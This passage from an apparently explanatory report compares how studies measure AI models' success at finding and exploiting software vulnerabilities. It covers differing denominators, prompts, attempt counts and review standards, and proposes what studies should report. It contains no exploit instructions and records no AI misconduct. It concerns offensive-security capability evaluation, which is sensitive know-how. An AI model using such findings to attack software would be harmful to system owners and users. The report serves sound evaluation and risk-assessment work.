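| **Project Glasswing** | Differs by project | Any | Expert judges the bug real | No hints | 1,752 reviewed findings | Mostly hired firms |
| **curl's review of OSS Scanner** | curl's own | Any | Maintainers judge it a vulnerability | No hints | 45 reports | Maintainers |

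Many success rates can't be compared because they have different denominators. ChainVul, CyberGym, AIxCC and AnonVul can measure the share of known flaws that a system finds or reproduces, while XBOW, Glasswing and the curl review measure the share of a system's reports that are correct. Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1% on CyberGym and 90.6% in Glasswing therefore measure different things, and they don't show that the model does better on real software than on the benchmark.

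Antiproof uses yet another denominator. Its 510 proofs of exploitability are 2.9% of its 17,574 candidates, but that percentage measures how coarse the first filter is, not how often the final reports are right.

Comparisons within one study are usually the safest. If two models attempt the same CyberGym tasks with the same description, tools and budget, and one scores clearly higher, that model is better at those tasks. But the setup can differ between models even within one study. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and the DeepSeek models in a minimal agent, so the differences between the models' results may come partly from the agent software.

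Judging the same findings by two standards is also sound. The maintainers of curl did this with OSS Scanner's reports, and found that 91% described real problems and 11% described vulnerabilities. Since the reports and the reviewers were the same, the gap must come from the difference in standards. Adding a second standard to an existing study takes far less work than running a new one.

Success rates from CyberGym and AIxCC are not directly comparable, because CyberGym describes each flaw to the agent, while AIxCC's systems had to find the flaws themselves. The two look like the best candidates for a comparison between studies, since both use crashes in projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. A fair comparison would run one of the AIxCC systems on CyberGym without the descriptions, under the same limits on time and money as the other agents.

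When two studies differ in only one column of the table, the gap between their success rates can suggest how much that choice matters. Most pairs differ in four or more columns, so nobody can tell which choice produced the gap.

### What a study should report

For others to interpret a success rate, a study should state:

- the threat model, including the configuration and which defences were on;
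- the weakness classes it covers, with the number of cases in each;
- the evidence it required, in words, and how it counted duplicates and unresolved cases;
- the exact model, agent software, prompt, tools and hints, and the number of attempts;
- the number of findings at every stage, from the first candidates to the confirmed flaws, and how anyone selected the ones to check;
- who confirmed the findings, who paid them, and how often two reviewers agreed.

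The prompt can change a result more than the choice of model does. In the experiments by Galea Curmi and Wilde, GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 confirmed security flaws per run with a minimal prompt and 71.5 with a detailed one, though its share of false reports also rose from 13% to 28%. GPT-5.5 improved only from 80 flaws to 86.5 with the same change. A study that used only the minimal prompt would have greatly underestimated how many flaws GLM-5.1 could find.

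The number of attempts can affect a success rate just as much. According to Galea Curmi and Wilde, CVE-Bench reports success rates for both one attempt and five. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 30% chance of success on each one has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. Results also vary between runs on real code. In the 24-way comparison, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found across two runs.

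Studies should publish counts as well as percentages. XBOW's blog post is an advertisement, but it lists the outcome of every closed report, so readers can calculate the rate that suits their question. If it had given only "72% valid", readers wouldn't have known that 208 reports were duplicates.

### Should everyone use the same standard?

Every definition of success misclassifies some results, and which errors matter depends on what the figure is for. This is the drawback of having everyone adopt one definition, such as a demonstrated attacker gain, even though buyers could then compare figures directly and companies could no longer pick the standard that flatters their product.

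A researcher who wants to rank models needs a test whose mistakes affect all of them alike. An automatic check that misses one success in ten will usually still rank the models correctly if its misses are random. A judge that catches every success may still rank them incorrectly if it applies a looser standard to reports from its own company's model. The test should also be repeatable, so that other researchers can test later models in the same way.

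Maintainers who triage reports mainly need protection from false ones. In the invented mail-server example, requiring an exploit would cut the number of reports from 100 to 12, but it would also reject 18 of the 30 vulnerabilities. Missing that many might be acceptable for a volunteer with an hour a week, but not for a company that handles other people's mail and can afford a security team.

Risk assessment has the opposite priorities. For an AI developer deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding how worried to be, the worst mistake is to conclude that the model can't do something when it can. They should give it good tools and many attempts, and look closely at the near misses. If testers exploited 12 of 30 flaws in a week, assessors need to consider whether a determined attacker could exploit the other 18 in a month. Counting those 18 as failures, as a strict maintainer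 would, could make the model seem safer than it is.

AIxCC's accuracy multiplier takes away only 6% of a team's points when half of its submissions are wrong. This encourages teams to try difficult things, which suits a research contest, but it would be a mistake to use the same formula to decide which reports to send to volunteers.

Studies could avoid most of these problems by using a shared reporting format that lists which findings passed each test. Maintainers, researchers and risk assessors could then each apply their own standard to the same results. This would take more work than publishing one percentage, and companies with weak results would have little reason to do it voluntarily. Buyers, bounty programmes and scientific conferences are better placed to require it.
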